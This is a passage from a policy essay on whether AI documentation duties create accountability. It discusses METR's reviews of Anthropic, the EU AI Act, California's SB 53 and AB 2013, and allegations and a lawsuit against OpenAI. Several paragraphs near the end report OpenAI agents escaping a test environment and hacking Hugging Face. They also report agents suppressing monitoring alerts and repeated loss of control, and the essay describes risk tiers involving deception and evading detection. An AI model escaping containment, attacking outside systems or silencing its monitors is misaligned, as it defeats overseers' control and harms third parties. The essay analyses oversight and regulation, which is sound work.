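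This case is close to what defenders of documentation hope for. Anthropic wrote down an argument in enough detail for outsiders to question it, and the outsiders published their disagreement. The case also supports the critics, because a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after its comments, but readers had to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a harsher review to be published.

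Some evidence suggests that such reviews can change what a developer publishes. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes anticipated in the updated review. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some outside scrutiny, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

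Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026) described the terms in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers would have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR published, but could require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

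Giving METR deeper access did not necessarily give the public more evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR saw extensive private data for this work, but it disclosed in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial and safety concern, but the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement about evidence with several plausible interpretations. Cotra's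 hope that outsiders could read the evidence and reach their own conclusions was therefore only partly met.

METR's own independence is also disputed. A month before the October review, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges, who also co-wrote the critique of the transparency index, noted that METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that bank supervisors are backed by the state, whereas Anthropic could remove METR whenever it liked.

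METR's criticisms in October count against the suggestion that its ties make it useless as a critic, but they don't rebut the point about power, because Anthropic still had wide discretion over who examined its models before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had worked with it before, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the decision caused concern within the British government, but Anthropic released the model without the institute's tests.

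## Does a legal duty to document turn disclosure into accountability?

METR could inspect Anthropic's records only because Anthropic allowed it. A law can remove that choice by requiring a company to write certain documents, letting an official demand them and penalizing omissions. The EU AI Act sets separate documentation duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. California's AB 2013 covers training data, and its SB 53 covers catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53.

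| Law | Main documents | Who can read them | Who checks them | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Regulators | Usually the provider; regulators on demand | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, guidance for other firms, summary of training data | Regulators, other firms and the public respectively | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
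| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | The public | Nobody named | None in the statute | Yes |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report | The public | The attorney general, after a suspected breach | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The public | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |

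### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before selling it and to keep that documentation up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and parts of the list closely resemble the proposals of Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues. The annex uses the word "datasheets" for the records of training data, which must cover where the data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. Providers must also report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. This would require a form of disaggregated evaluation, which few developers do voluntarily.

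Regulators can demand this documentation and the training data, but the provider doesn't have to publish either. In most cases, nobody outside the company has to approve the documentation before the system goes on sale. Based on the draft law, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) expected in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* that companies would assess most applications themselves and that third-party assessment would be compulsory only in certain critical fields, such as medical technology. The final Act broadly kept that arrangement, so a provider of hiring software can examine its own file and declare that it complies.

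Brajovic and colleagues also asked employees affected by AI systems what they wanted, which was mainly to take part in development, so they could be sure the system worked, and to have its decisions explained. Technical documentation that goes to a regulator gives them neither. The Act lets anyone complain to a regulator, and it entitles people to an explanation of some important decisions from the organisation that used the system. These rights are closer to the remedy that Mitchell and colleagues imagined for "impacted individuals" than anything in a voluntary model card, though an injured person still depends on a regulator to inspect the documentation.

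None of these documentation duties applied in December 2026. The Act originally set an August 2026 start for most high-risk uses, but EU legislators postponed it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Legislators delayed the start partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical details. Brajovic and colleagues had pointed out this lack of detail in 2023, calling the requirements very abstract and finding no practical starting point for companies.

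### General-purpose models in the EU

The duties on general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, which regulators can request, and to give firms that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those who release a model under an open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models.

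Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Model Documentation Form is much like a model card, except that each item is marked for the AI Office, national regulators or downstream firms. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing this documentation. The public summary follows a separate European Commission template, which covers the main datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. A newspaper could probably learn from the summary whether its site was a major source, but a novelist could not use it to establish whether a particular book was in the data.

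Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets them and is its public summary of the fuller safety policy that the Code requires. OpenAI records its risk assessments in a model report and decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

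Keeping documents confidential can make them more useful to the officials who read them. A company has less reason to leave out a commercial secret if the regulator must protect it, and officials can ask follow-up questions. But academics and journalists, who discovered many of the faults that inspired model cards, can't check the documents for errors.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers that most voluntary evaluators lack. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Four months later, it is too early to judge how firmly the Office will use them, especially since a contested investigation can take years.

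### California's law on training data

AB 2013 comes closer than any other American law to making datasheets compulsory. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites. This applies to systems released since 2022. The documentation must include a high-level summary that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

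California's law does not assign anyone to check the summary and sets no penalty of its own. The state's attorney general could probably sue under its general law against unfair competition, but a vague summary may be enough to comply. The law requires only a "high-level" summary, so a developer has plenty of room to describe its sources only as publicly available web pages.

xAI objected even to this requirement and sued California. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, quotes the company's argument that a trade secret derives its value from secrecy, so forced disclosure destroys the property. xAI also pointed to court orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that allowed only the opposing lawyers to see training data. Those orders show that courts regard detailed training data as sensitive, but they are weaker evidence against a public summary, which can describe a dataset without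 revealing its contents. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, so developers still had to comply.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a much smaller group of companies. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

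When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. A system card or model card that contains the required information counts as the report, so a format that began as a voluntary proposal can now fulfil a legal duty.

Under SB 53, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This protection may be the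 law's best check on accuracy, since an employee can compare the published document with what happened inside the company.

California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An August 2025 draft, analyzed by Stanford Law School (2025), had a section on independent third-party audits that the final law lacks. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as "light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

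A stricter bill than SB 53 might not have passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. This helps explain why SB 53 requires companies to publish documents that the leading ones were already producing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model as SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. With its own staff, that office could routinely read developers' frameworks, which mostly outsiders have done so far under SB 53.

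### OpenAI and the missing risk tiers

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first accusation under the law, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk under its existing policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

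The new framework OpenAI published in May looked more precise. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defined three tiers of capability for each except manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. At tier 1 for loss of control, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. At tier 2, it can reliably evade detection across varied evaluations. At tier 3, even close monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. Outsiders would learn something important if OpenAI reported that a model had moved up a tier.

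In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its next three releases: GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards assigned a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI had instead tested GPT-5.6 and Astra against its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra at the highest level for cybersecurity. The most conspicuous gap was loss of control, a danger OpenAI itself had been warning about, because the older framework had no category for it.

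OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence on one point, because it never explicitly promised to print a risk tier in every system card. It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". The allegation is also weak on manipulation, for which no set of tiers exists.

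OpenAI's position is harder to defend on loss of control. Its framework commits it to reviewing the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI did that review, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results. Skipping the review may have broken its own framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI could still argue that tests reported under other headings assessed the same risks, and no court has ruled on the question.

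The possible penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court counted one violation per model and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. That is 0.6% of $500 million, the lowest annual revenue at which these duties apply. A court might count more violations, but the law also scales each penalty to the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the money, so the Midas Project can only publicise its allegation and press the state to act.

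The case is some of the best evidence in favor of documentation. A small nonprofit compared two public documents and found that one lacked a loss-of-control rating that the other, a written framework, had led readers to expect. The nonprofit could connect the omission to a legal duty, and it needed no access to OpenAI's models or staff. Without the framework, whether the rating should have been included would have been a matter of opinion.

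It also supports the critics, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, for example by using phrases such as "where appropriate". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The problem goes beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had exceeded such a vague threshold.

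### The attorney general's lawsuit

California has since taken OpenAI to court, though mainly over a different failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The next month, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the state's Department of Justice was already investigating when the Midas Project made its allegation in September, and it served the subpoena at the end of that month.

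California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the opening allegations concern escaped agents and poor monitoring, not missing tiers. The case could still test duties like those in SB 53, because prosecutors can use the unfair competition law against conduct that breaks other statutes.

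OpenAI's published statements are important to the suit. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and its monitoring as robust, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also relied on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue, which could be a much heavier consequence than a fine under SB 53.

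But published documents did not give the state everything it needed. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. If OpenAI loses the case because it was candid about its monitoring, other developers may disclose less unless the law requires disclosure.

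SB 53's incident rules might not have required disclosure of the hack, because most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A cyberattack that injured nobody would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Federal standards and promised auditors

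A common standard would reduce companies' freedom to choose their own wording. In September 2025, a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, produced a "zero draft" of one, with templates for documenting datasets and models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) describes the plan to pass such drafts to the International Organization for Standardization.

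Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to keep the templates current by comparing them with the 1.6 million documentation files they downloaded from Hugging Face. Software can do this quickly, but their simplest measure counts a card as a match if one of its headings shares at least a quarter of its length with a heading in the draft. A match doesn't show whether the text under the heading is complete or true. Updating a standard to reflect common practice could also build in common omissions, such as the missing sections on limitations. Following the standard would be voluntary unless a law or a contract required it.

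Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The commitment implements an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The news site Semafor described that accord as "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

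Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so companies will choose their auditors before they have settled part of what those auditors should examine. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposals for regulating advanced AI and argued that third-party audits would depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Companies could still hire capable auditors and give them generous access, but the accord is nonbinding, so no court can make them do so or make them publish the findings.
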